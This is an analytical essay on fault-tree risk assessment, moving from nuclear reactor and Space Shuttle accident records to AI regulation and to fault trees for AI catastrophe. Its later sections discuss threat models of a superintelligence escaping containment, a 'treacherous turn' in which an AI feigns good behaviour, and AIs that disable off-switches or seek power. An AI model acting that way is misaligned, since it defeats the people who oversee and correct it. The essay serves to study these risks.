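| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reactor ever connected to the grid (Cochran) | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | 15 |
| Commercial reactors, significant melting (Raju) | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 | 10 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident (Raju) | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 | 8 |
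| US water-cooled reactors only (Siu and colleagues) | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 | 5 |
| Three famous accidents (Benjamin and colleagues) | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| The same three, more recent total (World Nuclear Association) | 3 | over 20,000 | over 6,700 | 3 or less |

Every way of counting the meltdowns gives a higher rate than the study estimated. Raju insists on counting Fukushima as three meltdowns, because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years in the denominator. That is right for an average rate per reactor, but it overstates how much evidence there is, since one tsunami caused all three.

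The 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a quite different type, is not a fair test of it. The relevant record is one accident, Three Mile Island, in 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate had been the study's estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 17 per cent, so Three Mile Island does not refute the estimate. Siu and colleagues used the accident record alone to calculate a 90 per cent range for the American rate of about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250 reactor-years. That range includes Rasmussen's estimate and a rate 16 times higher.

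The estimate fits the worldwide record less well. At a rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the probability of three or more independent accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4 per cent, and the probability of six or more in Raju's total of reactor-years about one in 7,000. Benjamin and colleagues partly defend the estimate by classifying only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew about, which leaves one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. The original study had left out the poor control-room instruments that worsened Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl began with errors of commission, which risk analyses of the time did not cover. These omissions explain why the estimate was too low but do not make it accurate, because people living near a reactor face the omitted risks as well.

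Raju mainly disputes much lower estimates of core-damage frequency. Areva and Westinghouse estimated 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year for their new designs, and Indian officials gave 10⁻⁷ for a Russian one. Raju assumes that accidents occur at random at a constant rate, initially gives all possible rates equal weight, and updates on the historical record. He finds a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is 10⁻⁷ or lower. He reports that the conclusion holds even if safety improves exponentially over time.

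Siu and colleagues reject this kind of comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all plants as interchangeable. Estimates for American plants then in operation ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and owners had changed many plants after earlier accidents. The objection has merit for the new Areva and Westinghouse designs, since neither had yet run when Raju's data ended. But for the same reason, nothing in the operating record supports figures as low as 10⁻⁷, and anyone who believes them is relying on the model being complete.

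Near misses provide more data than meltdowns. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied events in which part of an accident sequence occurred, mainly at Western plants. They found large improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent core-damage frequency similar to the plants' own estimates. This is the best evidence that current estimates of total core-damage frequency are about right, but it is not fully independent, because the researchers used parts of the risk assessments they were testing.

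### Apollo and the Shuttle

NASA's early estimate for Apollo, by contrast, was far too pessimistic. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, someone early in the programme calculated the probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely, and found it "unacceptably low". The figure usually given is below 5 per cent. NASA largely gave up such calculations and relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other qualitative methods. Six of the seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded, and all seven crews came home. At 5 per cent per attempt, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million.

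NASA then designed the Space Shuttle without numerical risk analysis. Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, blames this decision for an unnecessarily dangerous design and, ultimately, for both fatal Shuttle accidents. That causal claim is hard to establish, but without an agreed estimate, managers and engineers judged the risk very differently. According to collectSPACE, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the *Challenger* accident, pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

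*Challenger* broke up on the 25th shuttle flight, in January 1986. The table shows the probability of at least one loss in 25 flights under different estimates, including two by outside analysts and one that NASA made decades later.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
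| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| NASA, in hindsight | 1 in 9, later 1 in 10 | 94% |

A single accident is enough to discredit the managers' figure but cannot decide between the bottom three rows.

NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after *Challenger*. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA study, adjusted the Shuttle's latest risk model to the design of earlier flights and calculated their actual risk. The risk for the first flight was one in 12, slightly lower than in the news report. The risk barely changed over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents. It also rose once, by about 80 per cent, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to strike the Shuttle. Over the whole programme, the risk fell by almost a factor of ten.

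These hindsight figures also come from a model and may be too high. If they are right, the 24 flights before *Challenger* had only a 7 per cent chance of all returning safely. The programme lost two of its 135 flights, or one in 68.

Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate what a careful analyst could have calculated at the time. They replaced the high probabilities of booster failure and debris strikes, which NASA learned from the two accidents, with much lower ones. This lowered the estimated risk of the first flight from one in 12 to about one in 42. They estimate that the actual risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. Such an assessment would still have been far more accurate than the managers' figure.

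### Accurate totals and useful rankings

Defenders of fault trees often mean that the trees find weaknesses worth fixing, which can be true even if the totals are wrong. The evidence for this is good in nuclear power. Siu and colleagues credit the 1975 study with showing that a small pipe break could matter more than the large one that plants were designed to survive. It also drew attention to human error, common-cause failures and equipment that nobody had classed as safety equipment, such as the auxiliary water supply. Later assessments identified the loss of all electrical power as a major danger, years before it happened at Fukushima. A French study found that a shut-down reactor could, under some conditions, be about as risky as one at full power, and American analysts then began to examine shutdowns too.

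Owners and regulators acted on many of these findings. The estimated chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States fell from about one in 100 per year in the mid-1990s to one in 200 two decades later. Part of the fall came from better modelling rather than safer plants.

A fault tree can correctly estimate how much a design change reduces risk even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates a plant's core-damage frequency at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and calculates that a new pump would lower it to 3 × 10⁻⁵, but overlooks an earthquake risk of 10 × 10⁻⁵ that the pump does not affect. The true frequencies are 15 × 10⁻⁵ without the pump and 13 × 10⁻⁵ with it. The analyst is right that the pump removes 2 × 10⁻⁵, but wrong that this cuts the risk by 40 per cent, since the actual cut is 13 per cent. The analyst's ranking of risks is also wrong, because the earthquake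 should have come first.

The ranking of risks also depends on how complete the analysis is. Rasmussen's team gave the Browns Ferry fire only a cursory analysis, and later studies found that fires could contribute significantly to risk. The Shuttle is a worse case, because an assessment before 1986 would probably have ranked booster failure and debris strikes well down its list, and these later destroyed two Shuttles. Hamlin found that the risk fell substantially only after accidents had made its main sources obvious.

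In 1978, Lewis and colleagues advised that where data are inadequate, analysts should still use fault trees to work out how accidents could unfold, state the limits of their knowledge, and resist pressure to quantify what they cannot.

### Why the method worked as well as it did

Nuclear analysts had little evidence about meltdowns but plenty about parts. Engineers can pool failure records from different plants because a pump in one is much like a pump in another. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC compared operating statistics with the values in earlier risk assessments and found the component figures generally consistent. The NRC also compared whole safety systems, which is where fault trees are mainly used. The estimates agreed reasonably well with the statistics for four of the five types of system, and there was too little operating data to judge the fifth. This was the most direct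 test of fault tree estimates, though it covered failures of safety systems, which fall well short of a meltdown.

Physics also limited what the trees had to cover. Rasmussen's team knew where a plant kept its radioactive material and that a large release required the fuel to melt. The team missed a path to melting, but it knew what kind of disaster to look for.

Repeated operation exposed failure paths that analysts had missed, provided that engineers fixed each one and made no other design changes. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of the Shuttle and of three rocket families halved about every 40 flights while unknown risks made up most of the total. The American Delta rocket started with almost no unknown risk because its designers had already replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor, Thor. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers rushed through development,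 started with a total risk about ten times the known risk.

The three analysts use these histories to derive a correction for unknown dangers. They add nothing for a system that has completed at least 125 flights or equivalent cycles and whose risk has levelled off. For a new system that combines unfamiliar technology with extreme time pressure and puts schedule well ahead of safety, they suggest adding up to nine times the calculated risk.

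## What fault trees have been proposed for AI catastrophes?

Unlike analysts of reactors and rockets, anyone drawing a fault tree for an AI catastrophe has neither decades of failure records nor a fairly clear idea of the accident they fear. Demand for this kind of analysis has still grown, because regulators now expect AI developers to work out how their models could cause a disaster.

### What regulators ask for

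Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by using the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in other ways. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

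Companies that sign the Code promise to model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines "risk modelling" and "state of the art" without naming a method. Risk modelling is a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, which is a fair description of drawing a fault tree. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

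Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they could do this without ever calculating a probability, because the Code accepts estimates in words. One of its examples is a score of "moderate". Signatories must take their risk modelling into account when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the thresholds they apply can be based on the model's capabilities alone.

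*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts that found no consensus on the state of the art, or on whether fault trees, event trees or some other structure suits a given class of AI risk. Neither of the two leading proposals the paper compares is a fault tree.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) also leaves the choice of method to developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that large developers must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their assessments when they release models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws,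 according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The case for risk modelling, and a doubt about trees

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, criticises developers for mostly measuring what their models can do. An evaluation may show that a model can write malicious software, but the chance of a damaging attack also depends on who uses the model, which targets they choose and how well those targets defend themselves. A capability score is therefore only one input to a risk model.

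Touzet and colleagues want developers to combine scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm with estimates of how likely and how severe each scenario is. Developers usually do these two kinds of work separately. Estimates made without scenarios may leave out whole routes to disaster, and choosing between safeguards requires estimates as well as scenarios. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

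They prefer numbers where possible, because numbers make it easier to compare risks, find the step where AI adds the most danger, and state how uncertain an estimate is. They also warn that people trust figures too readily and that a quantitative estimate is not necessarily more accurate than a verbal one. For fault trees, they suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which routes to quantify first.

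Touzet and colleagues argue, in part, that risk modelling helped make industries such as nuclear power and aviation safer. The nuclear record partly supports this, but they concede that AI has little historical data and that nobody has a blueprint of a model's internal logic. Their case for writing down scenarios is therefore stronger than their case for quantifying them.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, were more doubtful about fault trees. They searched an international standard and the practice of four industries, found more than 100 techniques for assessing risk, and selected ten for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Fault trees were not among the ten. They thought that fault trees and event trees, used on their own, "may be too simplistic" to give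 deep insight into AI catastrophes.

Their reason is that such catastrophes involve technical, economic and political factors that affect one another, whereas a fault tree reduces them to yes-or-no events in straight causal chains. For example, if two companies keep shortening their safety tests in response to each other, their decisions form a causal loop, which a fault tree cannot represent.

Koessler and Schuett qualify their verdict by adding that variations on fault trees may be very useful. Their ten techniques include two close relatives, the bow-tie diagram and the fishbone diagram. The fishbone diagram sorts the causes of an event into categories, and they describe it as a special type of fault tree. They excluded many techniques designed for hardware reliability, but advised reconsidering them if companies began to use one AI system to keep another in check, or if AI became part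 of critical infrastructure. The objection about loops applies much more to a race between companies than to the safeguards around a single agent, such as the permission check and backups in the hospital tree.

Even there, data are scarce. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that engineers in older industries know the limits of their safeguards from long experience, while many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained track record.

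### Choosing a top event

An analyst who decides to draw a tree anyway must first say what disaster it is for. Three possible top events lead to very different trees:

| Top event | Gate at the top | Safeguards the tree covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | OR, over unrelated disasters | Every safeguard against every disaster |
| Loss of human control | OR or AND, depending on the definition | Those that keep people in control |
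| A blackout caused by one company's AI agent in 2027, with more than 50 casualties | AND | Those at that company and its customers |

"AI catastrophe" is the event people most want to understand and the hardest to analyse. Koessler and Schuett define catastrophic risk loosely as widespread and significant harm, for example several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Each would need its own tree under the top OR gate, and the gate would need another input for any risk the list omits.

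The phrase also has no time limit, so its probability is undefined. If the risk were a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over fifty. Two experts who agree about the danger could therefore give very different figures because they had different periods in mind.

"Loss of human control" is narrower, but it is a condition that may develop gradually or last only a moment. Under the Code, it means that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That could mean losing any one of the three abilities, which calls for an OR gate, or losing all three, which calls for an AND gate. If an AI office assistant ignores an instruction but its user can still switch it off, people have lost control of it under the OR gate but not under the AND gate.

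Choosing this top event also leaves some safeguards out of the tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram with the loss of control over a powerful AI agent at the centre. They put red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, on the left because it may prevent the loss, and international shutdown protocols on the right because they limit the harm afterwards. A fault tree for the loss of control covers only the left side. The sketch also puts human oversight on the right, though it is unclear what overseers could do once people have lost effective control.

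A bounded event is much easier to analyse, and SB 53 comes close to defining one. It covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the harm must come from a single incident involving loss of control, autonomous crime or help with weapons of mass destruction. This definition specifies the harm but not the place or the period.

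Suppose an analyst adds both, and the top event is that during 2027 an AI agent in a particular electricity company's control room causes a blackout in which more than 50 people die or are seriously injured. Everyone could agree afterwards on whether this had happened. Three conditions go under an AND gate: the agent sends a harmful command, the protective equipment and the operators fail to stop it, and the power stays off for longer than hospitals and households can cope. Engineers have records for protective equipment and backup generators, so only the agent's behaviour lacks ordinary failure data.

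However, the tree covers very little. It leaves out every other company and every other kind of disaster. It would also exclude a blackout with 40 casualties, or 30 blackouts with two casualties each. Legislators face the same difficulty. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack by an OpenAI system.

Boeing could cover the Minuteman missile with three top events because a missile can do only a few things. A general-purpose model can do so many things that no short list of bounded events covers all of "AI catastrophe". Fault trees for bounded events are still the better choice for anyone who wants a probability that later events could confirm or refute.

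### Barrett and Baum's superintelligence tree

The most detailed fault tree for an AI catastrophe is ASI-PATH, which Barrett and Baum presented in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). It has a very broad top event and models how an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, might seize control from humanity and cause a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum based its structure on the published literature.

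In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version designs a more intelligent successor, in a process called takeoff, until one becomes superintelligent. The ASI then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely. The top of the tree looks like this:

```
ASI catastrophe                                          (top event)
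└─ AND
   ├─ An ASI gains decisive strategic advantage
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ 1. Superintelligence from takeoff is possible
   │     ├─ 2. Someone creates a seed AI
   │     └─ 3. Containment fails
   └─ The ASI's actions are unsafe
      └─ AND
         ├─ 4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
         ├─ 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe
         └─ 6. Nothing deters the ASI
```

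All six conditions must hold, but not all of them are failures in the engineering sense. Condition 1 is either true or false, so a probability for it would express only epistemic uncertainty. Writers disagree about condition 5. Some expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to become cooperative by itself, while others argue that even an AI built to play chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. If Bostrom is right that nobody could deter an ASI with such an advantage, condition 6 is certain and the gate effectively has only five inputs.

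Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an ASI is not itself a catastrophe. Anyone who considers it a catastrophe would make "an ASI gains decisive strategic advantage" the top event. That would remove conditions 4 to 6 from the tree, along with most research on giving AI safe goals.

The seed AI branch lists the ways in which someone might build one:

```
2. Someone creates a seed AI
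└─ OR
   ├─ AI of novel design
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ AGI
   │     │  └─ OR
   │     │     ├─ Network or organisation of AIs
   │     │     └─ Other AGI
   │     ├─ Self-improvement specialist
   │     ├─ Neuromorphic AI
   │     └─ Other novel design
   ├─ Whole brain emulation
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Scan a human brain
   │     ├─ Translate the scan into digital form
   │     └─ Simulate the result
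   └─ Other seed AI
```

A self-improvement specialist is worse than humans at most things but skilled at programming and AI research. Neuromorphic AI copies part of the human brain, and whole brain emulation copies all of it.

The containment branch has two layers. The first, limits on takeoff, may fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft takeoff, which is slow enough that they can. Either kind may come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software, so there are six ways this layer can fail. The second layer is containment of the finished ASI, which fails if the project uses none or if the ASI escapes.

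The paper contradicts itself about how the two layers combine. In one sentence, containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails. In the next, an ASI gains its advantage if a seed AI takes off *and* the resulting ASI is not contained. Only AND fits the paper's definition of containment, since an ASI that stays securely confined has gained no advantage, however fast it took off. If each layer independently had a 0.3 chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 0.09 with AND and 0.51 with OR.

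For condition 4, Barrett and Baum distinguish three approaches to making an AI's goals safe: proving mathematically before launch that the goals will be safe, steering the AI by reward and punishment during takeoff, and anything else developers might try. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these failures can happen before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic events. The three approaches make sense only under an AND gate, because a project that never attempts a proof might still make the AI's goals safe by reward and punishment.

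If the containment layers are also joined by an AND gate, the tree has 7 × 12 × 1,000 = 84,000 minimal cut sets, because there are 7 ways to create a seed AI, 6 × 2 = 12 ways for containment to fail and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways for all three approaches to fail. Every set contains at least nine events. That many would suggest a very safe design in a reactor, but not here, because a single careless developer could decide not to attempt any of the three approaches, and the tree would count that decision as three separate failures.

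### The "other" nodes and the interventions

Several branches end in a catch-all such as "other seed AI" or "other failure". These nodes make the tree formally complete, but nobody can study an unknown design or look up its failure rate. Under an OR gate, a catch-all can only raise the calculated risk, because it adds another way to fail. "Other types of attempts fail" is under an AND gate, where it can only lower the risk, because it allows for a safety method that nobody has thought of. Deleting every "other" node would therefore understate the risk in some parts of the tree and overstate it in another.

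Barrett and Baum also added decision nodes, which ordinary fault trees lack. They borrowed these from influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how one thing affects another. A decision node represents a choice people can make, and its arrows point to the events that the choice could make more or less likely.

| Intervention | What it involves | Events it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Panels that can halt or defund risky research | Every route to a seed AI, and the creation of an ASI without containment |
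| Enhancing humans | For example, brain-computer interfaces that help people keep up with AI | The three soft takeoff routes |
| AI confinement | Restrictions built into the AI, such as allowing it only to answer questions | The ASI's escape from containment |
| AI enforcement | Other AIs that stop it from gaining the advantage | The ASI's escape from containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Funding, shared tools and norms of responsibility | All 30 failures to make goals safe |

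Each arrow can have a different strength. A review board might easily notice a large laboratory building neuromorphic AI but miss an intelligence emerging from the internet. The diagram is a useful list of places to intervene, but it is hard to quantify because the interventions have 45 arrows in total, and each would need its own estimate of effect. The 2016 paper contains no probabilities, though later work added numbers to a version of the tree.

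### What AI development has overtaken

ASI-PATH predates today's large general-purpose models, and some of its assumptions no longer fit. An AI trained on vast amounts of text would go under "other AGI" in the seed AI branch, if anywhere. The tree gives much more detail to brain emulation, which is not how the leading companies build AI. Its self-improvement specialist category has held up better, since it describes AI whose programming skill would matter before it matched humans at everything.

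The model also assumes a single launch, with safety work either before or during takeoff. Developers now release one AI model after another, and people use each of them widely while the next is in training. A company can therefore correct faults between versions, which the tree does not show. But a faulty AI model may also be in use in thousands of places before anyone regards it as dangerous.

In 2016, confinement could still mean keeping an AI cut off from the world, but companies now routinely connect models to tools and the internet. According to GovAI's report, models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. None of this requires superintelligence, yet ASI-PATH has no branch for an AI that escapes its restrictions and causes damage without dominating the world, or for people who deliberately use a model to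 attack others.

The approach based on mathematical proof is even further from current practice. Developers do not write a model's goals into its code. Touzet and colleagues describe models as grown through optimisation, and call for research into provably safe systems because today's are too opaque for such guarantees. That approach has therefore failed for now, and safety depends on the other two. Developers now routinely steer models by reward and punishment, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But they do this before release, not during a takeoff.

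Barrett and Baum expected to revise the model. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), they drew a simpler tree with four conditions: an ASI is physically possible, someone builds it, it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. In that tree, people can also build an ASI without a seed AI. This version has less detail that could become outdated, but shows fewer places to intervene.

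### When nobody knows the gate

Barrett and Baum also drew an alternative version of condition 4, organised by specific safety measures. They did not know how those measures combine, so they labelled two of the gates "AND/OR?".

The lower gate joins four measures that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals that survive self-improvement, openness to further training, and "other" measures. If any one measure is enough to make the AI safe, all four must fail before safety fails, and the gate is AND. If the AI needs all four, one failure is enough, and the gate is OR. Suppose each measure has a 0.3 chance of failing, independently of the others:

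AND: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.008
OR: 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.76

The OR figure is 94 times the AND figure, although every basic event has the same probability in both. Better data on the measures would not remove this difference. If research halved each probability estimate to 0.15, an OR gate would still give 0.48, about 59 times the original AND figure.

The upper gate joins the failure of these built-in measures to the failure of measures taken during takeoff. If the latter also have a 0.3 chance of failing, there are four possible results:

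| Gate for the built-in measures | Upper gate | Probability that goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.002 |
| OR | AND | 0.23 |
| AND | OR | 0.31 |
| OR | OR | 0.83 |

Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates. Weighting all four combinations equally gives an average of 0.34. A reader might take that to mean the risk is moderate, but the combinations disagree, and the risk may be almost negligible or more likely than not.

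The right structure could also combine AND and OR. Barrett and Baum give one example in which safe goals are useless unless they are also stable, and another in which an AI open to training needs neither. Both can be true, in which case the built-in measures fail only if the goals are unsafe or unstable, the AI is closed to training, and the other measures fail. If each of these four conditions has a probability of 0.3, the probability that the built-in measures fail is 0.51 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.046, between the results for a plain AND and a plain OR.

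An engineer can usually determine the type of a gate by inspecting the pipes and valves. A future AI's goals can't be inspected this way, so the choice of gate is a research question. Barrett and Baum reached the same conclusion and named the combination of measures needed for safe goals as a key uncertainty. Identifying that uncertainty is useful and did not require estimating any probabilities.

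### An election tree without brackets

Gates can also be unclear because nobody has written them out properly. In a table of techniques, Touzet and colleagues give a short example of a fault tree for AI. Its top event is that an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises a democratic election. They list four events below it:

- A: AI generates highly convincing fake media.
- B: human overseers fail to detect the fakes.
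- C: AI targets the disinformation at persuadable voters.
- D: a platform's recommendation algorithms amplify it.

They join these as A AND B OR C OR D, without brackets. By the usual convention, AND binds more tightly than OR, as multiplication does in arithmetic. But someone could also take the three events joined by OR as alternatives that each need A:

| Reading | Minimal cut sets | Probability if each event has 0.3 |
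|---|---|---|
| (A AND B) OR C OR D | {A,B}, {C}, {D} | 0.55 |
| A AND (B OR C OR D) | {A,B}, {A,C}, {A,D} | 0.20 |

The two readings lead to different policies. Under the first, targeting and amplification are each a single point of failure, and preventing AI from producing convincing fakes lowers the probability only from 0.55 to 0.51. Under the second, every cut set contains A, so the same measure lowers the probability to zero.

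Neither reading is convincing. The first implies that targeted delivery destabilises an election even if there are no fakes to deliver, and the second that undetected fakes do so even if they reach hardly anyone. Applying Boeing's test of whether an event would by itself cause the one above it reveals both mistakes. A more plausible tree would be A AND B AND (C OR D), in which AI produces the fakes, nobody catches them, and either targeting or amplification brings them to voters. Its minimal cut sets are {A,B,C} and {A,B,D}, and its probability is 0.046. Adding brackets to the original line can't produce this tree, because one OR has to become an AND.

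The example is a single table entry meant to introduce the technique, so it would be unfair to judge SaferAI's wider argument by it. A finished analysis would need to specify the election and define what counts as destabilising it. It would also need to include the steps between a voter seeing a fake and the election being destabilised, such as enough people believing the fake and officials failing to correct it in time.

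## What happens when numbers are put into an AI fault tree?

A year after publishing ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum worked with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, to assign probabilities to its six main conditions. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) starts from a published disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, another prominent writer on superintelligence. The three researchers chose the probabilities themselves, based on each man's arguments.

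### Bostrom and Goertzel in numbers

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three of the six conditions, including whether containment fails. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people could still reprogram it, and takes control once it is strong enough. Goertzel doubts that an AI of middling intelligence could keep up the deception, and expects its bad values to show early, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble".

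Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about whether people will fail to give the AI safe goals. Bostrom thinks human values are so complicated that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand. Goertzel accepts that values are harder to learn than most concepts, but points out that AIs keep getting better at learning complicated things.

The last disagreement is about whether an AI with bad goals would improve them by itself. Bostrom expects it to protect the goals it has, since a future self with different goals would not pursue its current ones. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on values such as joy, growth and choice, though he concedes that people might find some versions of these abhorrent.

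Baum and colleagues gave each position a probability, and then weighted the positions by how convincing they found them:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| 4. Humans fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
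| Probability of catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | | | 0.25 |

The bottom row is the product of the three above it. The other three conditions do not appear because Baum and colleagues set their probabilities to 1, assuming that superintelligence is possible, that someone creates a seed AI, and that nothing deters the result.

They admit they had no justification for this. They thought the first and last of these conditions were close to certain, but that the creation of a seed AI was "by no means guaranteed". If its probability were 0.1, the blended result would be 0.025 instead of 0.25. The published figure is therefore best read as the chance of catastrophe once someone has built a seed AI, not as the overall chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

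Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's because their estimates in the table differ by a factor of 2.25 on human efforts to make the goals safe, 1.9 on the AI's own efforts and only 1.2 on containment. Baum and colleagues kept the containment gap small because detecting an AI's values early is only one part of containing it.

That choice limits how much new evidence can change the result. The paper gives the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people. Giving it full weight now would raise the total only from 0.25 to 0.30.

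The blend also assumes that if Bostrom is right about one of the three disputes, he is no more likely to be right about the others. With equal weights on both men, the blend gives 0.26. An analyst who thought that one of them was right about everything, but didn't know which, would average the two totals and get 0.31. The difference is modest here because only three conditions are disputed.

Baum and colleagues made their estimates "with little effort", for illustration, and warned that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The probability of 0.25 could be that far off only if it is too high, since the true value can be at most four times larger. They thought 0.25 was probably an overestimate. They also noted that both men could be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

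They valued the details of the analysis more than the totals, and their discussion of confinement supports this. Cutting an AI off from the world should make containment less likely to fail. But it may also deprive the AI of human contact that could teach it human values, and so make condition 4 more likely. Bostrom proposed isolating even the scientists on such a project, while Goertzel argued for openness.

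In the tree, confinement helps only if it lowers the probability of condition 3 by a larger factor than it raises that of condition 4. If it cut the probability of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.34, the benefit would disappear once the probability of unsafe goals rose from 0.55 to about 0.83. Nobody knows the size of either effect, but the tree shows which two quantities to compare.

### A bow-tie for loss of control

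A more ambitious calculation appeared in June 2026. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint, puts numbers on an entire bow-tie diagram. Its central event is that humans lose control, by 2070, of an advanced AI able to pursue its own strategy. On the left are six threats, each with two or three safeguards. The probability of losing control through one threat is:

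probability of the threat × probability of failure on demand of each safeguard

The authors add up the six results. The table uses the central values from their appendix:

| Threat | Probability | Safeguards and their probabilities of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.6, limits on computing power 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.01620 |
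| It seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Red teaming 0.5, international governance 0.55, limits on computing power 0.4 | 0.01980 |
| It pretends to share its developers' goals | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.02700 |
| Its values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.01485 |
| It disables its off-switch | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, spare kill switches 0.6, limits on computing power 0.4 | 0.02184 |
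| People use it as a weapon | 0.10 | Access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 0.02475 |
| Total | | | 0.12444 |

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and sandboxing means running it in a closed environment.

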